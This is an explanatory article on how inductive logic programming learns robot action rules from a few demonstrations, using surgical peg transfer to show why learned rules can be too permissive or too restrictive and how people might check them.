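# Checking logic rules that a robot has learned from a few demonstrations

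## What does a robot learn when it learns logic rules from demonstrations?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that, together with given background knowledge, explain a set of examples. It produces short statements of the form "this holds if these conditions hold", whereas a neural network stores what it learns as a large array of numbers. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and researchers have applied it to drug design, yeast genetics and, less often, robots.

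A person steers the robot through a task a few times, software turns the recordings into symbols, and a learning algorithm looks for rules for when the robot may take each action and what the action changes. A planner can then use these rules to combine actions in orders that nobody demonstrated.

For example, a surgical training robot with two arms might have to move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. An arm may move to a peg if the peg is reachable and free (has no ring on it). A learner with only a few demonstrations may pick up "reachable" and miss "free". The robot then works well until a peg it needs is occupied, and it carries a ring there anyway. Meli and Fiorini (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data*, obtained a rule that lacked the "free" condition from three recorded executions on a da Vinci surgical robot.

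Surgeons call the exercise peg transfer. It is one of five tasks in a standard training programme for keyhole surgery, and trainees who do it well also tend to do better in real operations, according to a study that *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020) cites. *A Multi-Arm Robotic Platform for Scientific Exploration* (2022) describes it as a dexterity exercise that has no medical significance in itself and that roboticists use as a benchmark.

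A learner that needs few examples is appealing in surgery largely because data is scarce, for legal and organisational reasons. Meli and Fiorini mention an earlier statistical method that needed 80 executions under identical conditions to reproduce peg transfer. The learner is also appealing because people can inspect the rules it produces. *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (2020) presents a planner that uses handwritten rules for a version of peg transfer, and lists explainable plans among the features an autonomous surgical system needs to be accepted. It proposes learning such rules from observed executions as the next step.

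### Facts, rules and examples

The building block of ILP is the predicate, a named property or relation that is true or false of particular things. Applied to named objects, a predicate gives a fact: `reachable(left, red)` states that the left arm can reach the red peg. A rule states that one thing holds if others do. For the ring task, the correct rule about moving to a peg looks like this:

```
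may_move(Arm, Peg) :- reachable(Arm, Peg), free(Peg).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables, so the rule applies to every arm and every peg, including pegs that no demonstration used.

An ILP task has three ingredients. Background knowledge, $B$, is the set of facts and rules that the learner has before it sees any example. The positive examples, $E^+$, are statements that should come out true, and the negative examples, $E^-$, are statements that should not. The learner has to return a hypothesis $H$, a set of rules, such that

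$$B \cup H \models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^-.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails", so the statement on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The background knowledge and the rules together must therefore entail every positive example and no negative one. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes this as by far the most popular form of the problem.

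An invented example illustrates the condition. Suppose the background states that the left arm can reach the red and blue pegs, that the right arm can reach the green peg, and that the red and green pegs are free. In the two positive examples, the left arm may move to red and the right arm may move to green. In the two negative examples, the right arm may not move to red, which is out of its reach, and the left arm may not move to blue, which has a ring on it. A rule whose only condition is `reachable(Arm, Peg)` fails because it entails that the left arm may move to blue. A rule whose only condition is `free(Peg)` fails because it entails that the right arm may move to red. A rule with both conditions passes because it allows both positive moves and neither negative one.

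Without the example about the blue peg, the rule with `reachable` alone accounts for all the remaining examples, and it is shorter than the correct rule. The formula gives no reason to prefer the correct rule, because it constrains the rules only on the supplied examples. Demonstrations rarely include the blue peg example, since a competent person doesn't try to put a ring on an occupied peg. Several rules usually fit the same demonstrations, so some methods, such as the one in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), work with the whole range of models that fit.

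The learner also needs limits on which rules it considers. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, describe a toy problem with eight predicates about numbers and lists. If each rule can have at most four variables and four literals (a literal is a predicate with its arguments, negated or not), there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A hypothesis can be any set of these rules, so there are at least $2^{3{,}183{,}545}$ hypotheses. A person therefore sets a language bias, which limits the predicates that may appear in a rule, the rule's length and the types of object its variables may stand for. Meli and Fiorini allowed up to five conditions per rule, which left about 10,200 candidate rules for each action.

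Cropper and Dumančić describe the choice of bias as a trade-off. If the bias is too weak, the search may never finish, and if it is too strong, it may exclude a good solution. In the ring task, the bias would be too strong if the person supplied no predicate from which the learner could build "free". The learner could then never include that condition in the rule, however many demonstrations it saw.

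Borys and Stepanova (2026) acknowledge in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* that much of this remains manual. In their simulated block-building task, they supplied the predicates, the list of concepts to learn, the bias for each concept and the encoding of the demonstrations. The robot therefore learns which combinations of the concepts they chose matter for each action.

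### From a recording to a plan

A recording of the ring task consists of numbers. Sensors in the robot give the position of each arm and the opening angle of each gripper, and a depth camera gives the positions of rings and pegs. Grounding is the step that decides from such data which predicates are true at a given moment. Meli and Fiorini do it with simple geometry:

- An arm is at a ring if the distance between the arm and the ring's centre is smaller than the ring's radius.
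- A ring sits on a peg if its centre lies within one ring radius of the peg's tip, and lower than the tip.
- A gripper is closed if its angle is below π/8. They chose this threshold by trial, because the sensor on a closed gripper does not read exactly zero.
- An object is reachable for whichever of the two arms is nearer to it along one axis of the board.

Next, another algorithm cuts the recording into segments and sorts them by type of action. Each segment becomes an example, which pairs an action with the facts that were true when it happened. An example might read "with these facts true, the left arm did this and the right arm did not". Each example also has a weight, which increases with the algorithm's confidence about the type of action. The learner produces rules from these examples, and the rules go to a planner along with the facts about the current scene.

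The planner needs three kinds of rules. Preconditions are what must be true before the robot may take an action. For example, an arm must be at a ring to grasp it. Effects are what an action makes true or false. Grasping closes the gripper and releasing opens it, and a general law of inertia keeps every fact the same until an action changes it. Constraints rule out combinations that must never occur, such as an arm moving to a peg that has a ring on it.

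The condition "and free" at the end of the correct rule can be written as a constraint or as part of the precondition for moving. Meli and Fiorini first write it as a constraint and then add it to the precondition, because learning a hard constraint takes negative examples, and a recording of what people did doesn't show what they must not do.

The preconditions and effects of all the robot's actions make up its action model, which is a kind of world model. Given the current facts, the robot can use this model to check whether an action is allowed and predict which facts will hold afterwards. By repeating this for each step, it can predict the outcome of a whole plan before it moves. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "symbolic world model" for predicates and actions of this sort. The team learned such a model from fewer than 15 human demonstrations,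 using a different search method from ILP, and a Boston Dynamics Spot robot used it to solve longer tasks than those in the demonstrations. Some systems learn only part of the model. For example, Borys and Stepanova take the effects of actions as given and learn which structures and placements the task permits.

Suppose the red ring starts on the left arm's side of the board and the red peg stands on the right arm's side. In a workable plan, the left arm moves to the ring, grasps it, pulls it off its peg and carries it to the centre. The right arm then takes the ring, moves to the red peg and lets go. If a blue ring is already on the red peg, the correct rule requires the planner to clear the peg first. Without the condition "free", the planner can skip those steps. The 2020 surgical planner searched for the fastest set of actions that respects the rules, and such a search will favour plans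 that don't clear the peg, because they are shorter.

A person can read such a model because each condition has a name. One rule that Borys and Stepanova's system learned is, in effect, that a block belongs on the lowest level if its material is stone. Anyone who knows the building task can judge whether this rule is right without knowing anything about machine learning.

How much a reader can understand of a rule depends on how the system decides whether each named condition is true, though. "Closed gripper" is defined by an angle that anyone can look up. In the system of Athalye and colleagues, software decides whether a predicate such as `NoObjectsOnTop` is true by querying a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. The name is plain, but readers can't inspect what makes the predicate true in a given image the way they can look up the gripper's angle.

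### How Popper and ILASP search

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper and his idea of falsification. Popper repeatedly generates a hypothesis that the language bias permits, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints on the rest of the search. If it generates the rule with `reachable` alone, the example of the occupied blue peg shows that the rule is too general. Any more general hypothesis must also fail, so Popper discards versions with fewer conditions or additional rules without testing them. The narrower rule that adds `free` survives. If a rule instead misses a positive example, perhaps because it requires a grey peg, it is too specific, and Popper discards everything narrower. The loop ends with the hypothesis that fits all the examples using the fewest literals,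 so `free` is left out when no example requires it. The 2020 version could not handle mislabelled examples. Popper now selects hypotheses by minimal description length, which trades the size of the rules against their mistakes, as *HyDI* (2026) describes. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) proposes a related score that penalises rules for covering too much, so a learner can work even when its examples are all of one class, as they tend to be when people demonstrate only successes.

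ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2020) describe in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, learns rules for a different kind of logic program. An answer set is a set of facts that satisfies the whole program and contains nothing without a justification, and a program may have one, several or none. In planning, each answer set is one possible course of events. A positive example is a partial description that has to fit at least one answer set, and a negative example must fit none. From the language bias ILASP constructs a finite list of candidate rules, and it then looks for the subset $H$ with the lowest cost:

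$$\text{cost}(H) = |H| + \sum_{e \text{ not covered}} w_e$$

Here $|H|$ is the length of the rules in literals, and $w_e$ is the penalty for leaving example $e$ uncovered. The penalties let ILASP tolerate noise, but they also mean that adding a condition lowers the total only if it avoids more in penalties than it adds in length. Adding "free" to the rule makes it one literal longer. If only one example requires the condition and its penalty is 10, adding the condition lowers the total by 9. If the penalty is 1, the total stays the same. ILASP can therefore treat a situation as noise and leave it out of the rules, however dangerous it is, if it occurred only once, in a stretch of recording that the software could barely label.

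### What is not known counts as false

No sensor in the ring task measures whether a peg is free. The handwritten reference rules of Meli and Fiorini express this as a negation, `not` applied to the statement that a ring is on the peg. In logic programming, `not` means negation as failure, where a statement counts as false if the program cannot prove it true. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with a program in which someone is happy if it is sunny and not a weekday. If it is sunny, the program concludes that the person is happy unless it can prove that it is a weekday. Adding the fact that it is a weekday therefore removes the conclusion.

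The robot treats a peg as free unless it has a fact recording a ring on it. If the camera misses the ring, that fact is absent, the `not` condition is true, and even a correct rule lets the arm go ahead. The wording of the predicate determines which way the robot errs. Athalye and colleagues let their vision-language model answer "unknown" and treat that as "false". An unclear image therefore stops the robot when the condition is like `NoObjectsOnTop`, but would let it proceed if the condition were like "not occupied".

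ILASP can learn rules that contain `not`, but the 2020 version of Popper learned only rules without negation, so a person would have had to define `free` in the background knowledge.

### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

A permissive error lets the robot take an action that the rules should forbid. A restrictive error forbids an action that the rules should allow. One rule can contain both, and the one that Meli and Fiorini obtained for moving to a peg does. With readable variable names and without the time steps, it is:

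```
move(Arm, peg, Colour) :- at(Arm, ring, Colour), reachable(Arm, peg, Colour).
```

The rule does not exclude a ring that already sits on the peg, which is the permissive error of the running example. It also uses the same `Colour` for the ring and the peg, so an arm at the red ring may go only to the red peg. But the board also has grey pegs, and in one of the three demonstrations a ring had to wait on a grey peg while another peg was in use. Because no ring is grey, the rule never allows a move to a grey peg, which is a restrictive error.

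A restrictive error typically leaves the planner with no plan or an odd detour, which a person can notice before the arms move. It can still cause harm in an operating theatre, where a robot that stops halfway is itself a problem. A permissive error produces a plan that looks fine and is often shorter than the correct one, so the error may go unnoticed until there is a collision.

Checking the rules can also mean either verification or validation. Verification means comparing the rules with a stated requirement. Given the requirement "no arm moves to an occupied peg", a program can search for a situation in which the rule above allows a move to a peg that already holds a ring, and it will find one immediately. Validation means checking whether the rules do what people want, which includes checking whether the stated requirements are the right ones. If the only requirement is "no arm moves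 to a peg outside its reach", the learned rule passes verification, but the robot still carries its ring to an occupied peg. Verification can catch the missing condition only if somebody has thought of occupied pegs, and the demonstrations gave no prompt to do so because nobody in them tried to use one.

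## Why do a few demonstrations leave more than one possible rule?

If a demonstrator never carries a ring to an occupied peg, the move may be forbidden, or the demonstrator may have had no reason to make it. Rules that forbid the move and rules that allow it both fit the recordings. The set of all rules that fit is called a version space, an idea that goes back to Tom Mitchell's work in 1982. Diego Aineto and Enrico Scala apply it to action models in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*.

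Three facts about a move to a peg are enough to show the problem. Write $r$ for "the arm can reach the peg", $h$ for "the arm holds a ring" and $f$ for "the peg is free". Each possible precondition is then a set of such facts. Suppose all three were true in every successful move. Then any subset of $\{r,h,f\}$ fits the demonstrations, and there are eight:

$$\varnothing,\ \{r\},\ \{h\},\ \{f\},\ \{r,h\},\ \{r,f\},\ \{h,f\},\ \{r,h,f\}$$

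The true precondition is $\{r,f\}$, because an arm can move to a free peg without holding a ring. The empty set $\varnothing$ fits the demonstrations just as well, but it imposes no conditions, so it would let either arm move to any peg at any time.

A thousand more demonstrations in which $r$, $h$ and $f$ are all true would leave the same eight possible preconditions. Aineto and Scala had this problem when they collected test data from standard planning problems. They found no new successful examples after the second of 20 problems, and had to make the actions more complicated to get more. Each extra fact that is true in every demonstration doubles the number of possible preconditions, so ten such facts leave 1,024.

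### How an example narrows the range

A program can keep track of a version space without listing every rule in it. A precondition with more facts is stricter, so the program only needs to store $L$, the strictest precondition that fits, and $U$, the set of the loosest ones. Every precondition between these also fits. At the start, $L$ contains every fact together with its negation, which makes the action impossible, and $U$ contains only the empty precondition.

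Let $s$ be the set of facts that were true when somebody tried the action. If the action succeeded, the updates are

$$L \leftarrow L \cap s, \qquad U \leftarrow \{u \in U : u \subseteq s\}.$$

When an action succeeds, the program removes from the strictest precondition any condition that was false at the time, since the action worked without it. It also discards any of the loosest preconditions that would have ruled out the action.

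If the action failed or somebody refused it, the update is

$$U \leftarrow \{u \in U : u \not\subseteq s\} \,\cup\, \{u \cup \{l\} : u \in U,\ u \subseteq s,\ l \in L \setminus s\}.$$

If a loosest precondition would have allowed the action, it is too loose. The program replaces it with versions that each add one condition from $L$ that was false at the time. If even $L$ would have allowed the action, the program discards $L$, and no possible precondition is left.

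In the ring task, the successful moves bring the boundaries to $L = \{r,h,f\}$ and $U = \{\varnothing\}$. Now suppose someone refuses a move to an unreachable peg while the arm holds a ring and the peg is free. Every precondition without $r$ would have allowed that move, so four of the eight drop out and $U$ becomes $\{\{r\}\}$. The remaining four treat a reachable peg as follows:

| Precondition | Carrying a ring to an occupied peg | Moving an empty arm to a free peg |
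|---|---|---|
| $\{r\}$ | allows | allows |
| $\{r,h\}$ | allows | forbids |
| $\{r,f\}$ (true rule) | forbids | allows |
| $\{r,h,f\}$ | forbids | forbids |

The shortest precondition allows collisions, while the strictest forbids harmless moves. The rule Meli and Fiorini obtained from their recordings is close to $\{r,h\}$, but it also requires the ring and the peg to have the same colour.

Two more examples would leave only one possible precondition. The first is a refused move to an occupied peg, with $r$ and $h$ true, which eliminates $\{r\}$ and $\{r,h\}$. The second is a successful move by an empty arm to a free peg, which eliminates $\{r,h,f\}$. The boundaries then meet at $\{r,f\}$. Aineto and Scala prove that if the boundaries meet at a precondition, it is the true one, provided the examples contain no errors and the true precondition is a plain list of conditions in the given vocabulary.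 However, a recording of competent work is unlikely to include either example, because trying to move to an occupied peg is a mistake and moving with an empty arm is pointless.

A refusal rules out fewer preconditions when it has two possible causes. If the peg had been both unreachable and occupied, the loosest boundary would have contained two preconditions, $\{r\}$ and $\{f\}$, and six of the eight preconditions would have remained possible.

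The examples can also rule out every candidate rule. Suppose an arm fails to reach a peg although $r$, $h$ and $f$ are all true, because the other arm is in the way. No subset of the three facts explains the failure, so the version space collapses. A collapse shows that an example is wrong or that the vocabulary lacks a predicate. This warning depends on having a failure among the examples, so with successes alone a missing predicate can go unnoticed indefinitely.

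Effects are ambiguous for a similar reason. If $s'$ is the set of facts true after the action, an effect $e$ fits when

$$s' \setminus s \subseteq e \subseteq s'.$$

A rule's effects must include everything that became true, and they may include anything that was true afterwards. An arm that carries a ring holds it both before and after the move, so "moving to a peg puts a ring in the gripper" fits every example. Under the precondition $\{r,h,f\}$, this effect causes no wrong predictions, because the model allows the move only when the arm already holds a ring. Under $\{r,f\}$, the model would predict that an empty arm arrives with a ring. A learner that loosens a precondition therefore has to get more of the effects right.

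### Choosing from the strict end or the loose end

Aineto and Scala build a model from each boundary. The safe action model uses the strictest preconditions, and they prove that it never allows an action that the true model forbids. The optimistic model allows an action if any of the loosest preconditions is met. They compared the two in four planning domains by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of allowed actions that are really possible) with recall (the share of possible actions that are allowed). The optimistic model generally scored higher after few demonstrations and the safe model scored higher after more, but neither was better in every case.

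F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, so it is a poor measure for surgery, where a collision is worse than a detour. The optimistic model's early lead therefore matters little.

Some robot learners use the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations. *SkillWrapper* (2025) computes a precondition as the intersection of all the states from which an action succeeded, which is the update for $L$ above. The resulting rules allow an action in every state from which it succeeded in the training data, but they may forbid a harmless action that nobody tried.

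ILP has its own version of the strict approach, in which bottom-up systems start from the examples and generalise only as far as they must. Cropper and Dumančić explain the central operation, the least general generalisation of two rules, which keeps what the rules share and puts variables where they differ. If the left arm carries a red ring to a red peg and the right arm carries a green ring to a green peg, the same variable replaces the pair "red in one, green in the other" wherever the pair occurs, so the generalised rule requires ring and peg to match in colour. A further demonstration in which a blue ring goes to a grey peg would remove that requirement.

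### Why short rules tend to be permissive

Popper and ILASP favour short hypotheses, as does much of current ILP. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025), for instance, first minimises the number of misclassified examples and then the number of literals. From the eight preconditions, this picks $\varnothing$, or $\{r\}$ after the refused move to an unreachable peg. A successful move cannot show that a condition is necessary, so when demonstrations show only successes, a preference for short rules tends to produce permissive errors.

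The preference for shorter hypotheses can also cause restrictive errors. A hypothesis may consist of several rules, each of which permits the action in some further case but adds to the length. Omitting a condition from a rule lets the robot act in more cases, but omitting a whole rule lets it act in fewer. Permitting moves to grey pegs, for example, would have required a more general rule or a second one. With clean examples, the learner has to cover every demonstrated success, so it can drop only cases that nobody demonstrated. With noisy examples, it can drop demonstrated cases as well.

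*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) measured how permissive learned rules can become. Its system learns preconditions and effects from images of a table before and after each action. Among models that fit equally well, its constraint solver favors sparse effects first, then sparse preconditions. In one simulated task, a robot rearranges five objects among seven places. The learned model had 101 states and 70 actions, or 7,070 state-action pairs. If an action was never recorded in a state, the system normally treats that as evidence that the action isn't allowed there. The model allowed nine unrecorded pairs with this evidence and 6,864 without it. The model learned without this evidence still reproduced every recorded transition exactly, but none of its plans reached the goal.

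### Making up for the missing failures

Negative examples can help rule out wrong candidates, but it is hard to know which ones to supply. *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025), which is about learning descriptions of data structures in computer memory, points out that good positive examples only have to be correct instances, while good negative examples have to cover every way a candidate rule could be wrong. In the ring task, a person who thought of using an occupied peg as a negative example could simply add the condition to the rule. The paper's method therefore learns the most specific predicate that admits all the examples.

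Another remedy is to treat actions that nobody demonstrated as counterexamples. Meli and Fiorini do this in a limited way. When the left arm moves, the example also records that the right arm did not make that move. They tested rules learned with and without these counterexamples against handwritten rules on 1,000 random scenes. Without the counterexamples, median recall was 1.00 for all six actions, but median precision fell as low as 0.13 for moving to the centre and 0.00 for extracting a ring. These rules allowed nearly all the correct actions but also many incorrect ones. For example, the learned rule for moving to a peg required only a closed gripper, so the arm could go to any peg.

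With the counterexamples, median precision was 1.00 for all six actions, but median recall for moving to a ring dropped to 0.50. The errors had shifted from permissive towards restrictive. The rule for moving to a peg still lacked the condition "free", which a median over random scenes can easily hide. This condition was probably missing because the counterexamples contrast one arm with the other. That contrast helps the learner find conditions on which the arms differ, such as reachability. It does little for "free", because a given peg is free or occupied for both arms alike.

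Ajith and Chamzas use a broader contrast, between the action somebody took and every other action in the same state. In the ring task, this would count against a move to an occupied peg whenever the demonstrator went elsewhere, but it would count equally against every harmless move the demonstrator didn't make. Ajith and Chamzas acknowledge that an unrecorded action may simply be untried, and they let the solver make exceptions with a penalty. They also had 12,000 recorded transitions for this task, collected with the aim of covering many states, whereas three demonstrations leave almost everything untried. Even in their study, gaps in the data made one plan through the recorded states longer than necessary. It takes 20 actions instead of four because the recordings do not include an arrangement that the shortcut passes through.

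Penalties can also partly replace negative examples. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* uses a score that penalizes a rule for allowing cases beyond those in the examples. Suppose ten moves are possible and the demonstrations contain three of them. If a rule allows all ten, it takes $\log_2\binom{10}{3} \approx 6.9$ bits to specify which three occurred. If a rule allows only four, it takes $\log_2\binom{4}{3} = 2$ bits. An extra condition that narrows ten moves to four therefore improves the score if it takes less than 4.9 bits to encode. On training sets with only positive examples, an approximate version of the score improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over a score that adds up size and errors, though none of the datasets came from robots.

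The calculation assumes that every move a rule allows was equally likely to appear as an example, but demonstrators don't choose moves that way. They avoid occupied pegs to prevent collisions, and they avoid empty-handed trips because those are useless. The score counts the absence of both kinds of move as evidence of a restriction, so it would tend to favour $\{r,h,f\}$ over the true rule.

Penalties for noisy examples, such as those in ILASP, can instead leave no rule. When Meli and Fiorini used a less accurate method to recognise actions, ILASP returned no rule for moving to a ring, so they added one that lets any arm move to any ring. For moving to a peg, both recognition methods led to the same rule without "free", so the quality of the recognition probably didn't cause that omission.

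### How much of the knowledge is in the bias?

If so many rules fit, it may seem odd that ILP learns anything useful from a few examples. Cropper and Dumančić report that it can often learn from a single one. Borys and Stepanova attribute this to the strong bias that background knowledge provides. A standard result by Blumer and colleagues from 1987 makes the connection precise. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses that contains the true one, and returns any hypothesis that fits $m$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ if

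$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence takes 44 examples for eight candidate preconditions, and 116 for the roughly 10,200 candidate rules per action in the surgical study. The three recordings contained only five moves to the centre and 21 releases. The bound covers the worst case, so a learner may well succeed with so few examples, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

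A second limitation, which matters more for safety, is that the formula's error rate covers only situations drawn from the same source as the examples. If that source never produces an attempt to use an occupied peg, the rule $\{r\}$ can have an error rate of zero and still cause a collision the first time a planner makes such an attempt. Collecting more examples from the same source would not change this.

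A smaller $\mathcal{H}$ reduces the number of examples needed, and a person can shrink it by adding knowledge. The most popular form of language bias is the mode declaration, which can also limit how often a predicate appears in a rule. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of limiting `parent` to two uses because people have at most two parents, a fact the learner didn't discover. A person can also add a constraint to the background knowledge, such as Cropper and Dumančić's example that forbids two companies from lending to each other if they have the same owner. An equivalent constraint for the ring task would forbid any move to an occupied peg, which would make the missing condition unnecessary.

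Critics of ILP say it relies too much on such handcrafted knowledge. In the ring example, somebody picked $r$, $h$ and $f$ out of everything a camera and two arms can measure. That left the learner only three yes-or-no choices, and the demonstrations didn't determine any of them. A person who keeps adjusting the bias until the learner produces the right rule has more or less written the rule themselves.

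The objection is weaker when the bias is general. Meli and Fiorini used only relative positions and the state of the grippers, which are useful in many handling tasks, and dropped a more specialised "in hand" predicate from their earlier work. Somebody could have chosen this vocabulary without knowing the rules of peg transfer. The learner inferred from the recordings that reachability matters for moving to a peg. But the vocabulary also allowed it to omit "free", even though it could have built that condition from the predicates it had. To design a bias that forced the learner to include the condition, someone would already have had to know about it.

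### Learning from what demonstrators avoid

Demonstrations contain some evidence about forbidden moves that the methods above mostly ignore. When people take a detour, something may have kept them from the direct route. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, use this to infer constraints from demonstrators who comply with them. The method has four steps:

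1. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the states that the demonstrators visited. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a large error marks a state that they would probably not visit.
2. A second learner works out the best way to do the task in a model that contains no constraints.
3. States on this unconstrained route that the first network reconstructs badly become negative examples. They would have been useful, and the demonstrators stayed away from them.
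4. A further network learns to separate these states from the ones the demonstrators visited. Its structure allows a person to read the result as a logical formula.

Baert and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that crosses a square area from one corner to the opposite corner, with part of the area off limits. The learned rule put the forbidden zone at $x < 10.9$ and $y > 7.6$. The learned and true zones overlapped in 86% of the area they cover together. This overlap fell to 81% when 10% of the demonstrations ignored the constraint, to 67% at 20%, and to 40% at 30%. They consider the method effective up to 20%, but at that level a third of the combined area is misclassified, which is a lot for a rule meant to prevent collisions. The demonstrators were also simulated agents, trained with the true constraint.

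The idea applies to the missing condition in the ring task. In the surgical recording where a ring had to wait on a grey peg, a planner without the constraint would have sent the ring straight to the occupied peg, so the recording contained a clue to the condition "free". The learner couldn't use this clue because it processed each action separately, together with the facts at that moment, and had no information about the operator's final goal.

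Using the clue requires a model of the task that is correct in everything except the constraints, including the demonstrator's goal. If the model leaves out something the demonstrator prefers to avoid, such as the strain of an awkward wrist angle, the method will treat that preference as a prohibition. The method also finds a constraint only where the direct route would have broken it. If all three recordings had started with the coloured pegs free, and no ring had ever had to go to an occupied peg, there would have been no detour to learn from.

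## Can a teacher find a wrong rule by reading it?

Anyone who has practised peg transfer knows not to carry a ring to an occupied peg. If the demonstrations leave that condition open, such a person could supply it by reading the learned rules before the robot moves. This would be a cheap check, but how well it works depends on what the reader has to do. Here is the learned rule for moving to a peg, with the colours left out:

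```
may_move(Arm, Peg) :- at_ring(Arm), reachable(Arm, Peg).
```

Reading it can call on three abilities:

- applying the rule to a case, such as a left arm that is at a ring and can reach the red peg
- predicting what the whole set of rules allows, such as whether any permitted plan ends in a collision
- noticing that a condition is absent

Someone can apply this rule perfectly and never find the error, because the correct answer to "does the rule allow this move?" is yes even when the red peg has a ring on it.

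Let $A$ be the set of situations in which the rules allow a move, and $G$ the set in which the move is acceptable. Applying a rule means deciding whether one situation $s$ is in $A$. To predict whether the rules are safe, the reader has to decide whether $A \subseteq G$, which involves thinking about every situation in $A$. In the ring task, the situations in $A$ but not in $G$ are those where the peg is occupied. Nobody has written $G$ down, so the teacher has to supply it from memory and think of an occupied peg without any reminder on the page. Finding this error therefore requires noticing what is absent, which researchers have studied least.

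### People can apply rules that they could not have found

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested how well people apply rules that an ILP system has learned. The title refers to a distinction that the AI researcher Donald Michie drew in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its results to people, who then do better than if they had studied only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues therefore define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying it briefly.

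The participants, 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog, had to identify the exothermic reactions in an invented chemistry. The concept had the same structure as "grandparent", and the ILP system Metagol had learned correct rules for it from a few examples. Half of the students first saw only the examples. Of these 22, 13 tried to write down the rules and one succeeded. The 21 who did not succeed averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24. Practice probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

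This is good evidence that people can use a learned rule they could not have worked out themselves. However, all the rules were correct, so nobody had to find a mistake. If a rule were faulty, a reader would still get full marks on the same test for following it, even if it led to a collision.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that people can mostly apply a rule correctly while misunderstanding what it covers. In it, 78 students answered questions about four short programs for family relations and gave each program a name. For the program that defined "grandfather", 46 students chose a wrong name but still answered an average of 5.15 of 7 questions correctly. The wrong names for "grandparent" were often too narrow, such as "grandfather". Missing a condition is a similar mistake, because the condition affects which cases the rule covers.

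### When an explanation makes people worse

More explanation does not always help. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP system had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Some participants saw text and pictures based on these rules during training, while others saw only which moves were correct.

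The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, with 29 in each group, all of whom had started with middling scores. The effect of the explanations depended on the problem:

| Positions winnable in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| one move | no clear difference |
| two moves | better than learning from examples alone ($p = 0.028$) |
| three moves | performance fell after the explanations ($p = 0.005$) |

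Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two bounds. One concerns how large a set of possible rules a learner can search. They assume that people learn a rule by searching among candidates, much as an ILP system does. If a group can take in at most $n$ clauses (single "if" rules), the bound on the number of candidates is

$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of templates for clauses, $p$ the number of predicates, and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game had $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$. The online participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two clauses, which gives $4^2 \times 2^6 = 1{,}024$ candidates. A group of students seemed to manage four clauses, which gives about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34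 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that explaining a rule beyond the bound does harm, because people learn only part of it.

The other bound is on the effort of applying a known rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to process while working through the rule. They predict that an explanation won't help if applying the rule takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. For example, anyone can see a win in one move, so explaining it saves no effort.

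The evidence for the window is fairly thin. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four clauses from participants in the same study they then used to support the theory. The main comparison included only nine students, two of them without explanations, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. I have more confidence in the general finding that explanations can harm than in the exact limits.

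The ring rule has one clause and two conditions, so it should be easy to take in, but this is partly because a condition is missing. A measure that rewards short, easily applied rules would rank it as more comprehensible than the correct rule, which is longer. The window is more relevant to a full action model than to a single rule. Meli and Fiorini's system learned rules for six actions, which is already more clauses than either group could describe in the game, although a teacher can read them one at a time.

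Reading the rules in a suitable order may help a teacher understand a longer rule set. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught merge sort to people with no programming background. Participants understood more when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity, with merging before sorting. A teacher might likewise understand a robot's rules better by reading the definition of "reachable" before the rules that use it.

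Another option is to have a language model translate the rules into ordinary prose. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, built a system to explain a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. An ILP system learned the strategy as a set of programs, some language models interpreted the code, another wrote an explanation, and others graded the result. The 144 people in the analysis learned without explanations, with the generated ones, or with short ones written by experts. They then chose which tests to run to find faults in circuits and water pipes, and to find a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three domains. In an exploratory analysis of the circuit problems, people who did well on their first trial benefited from the experts' explanations but not from the generated ones.

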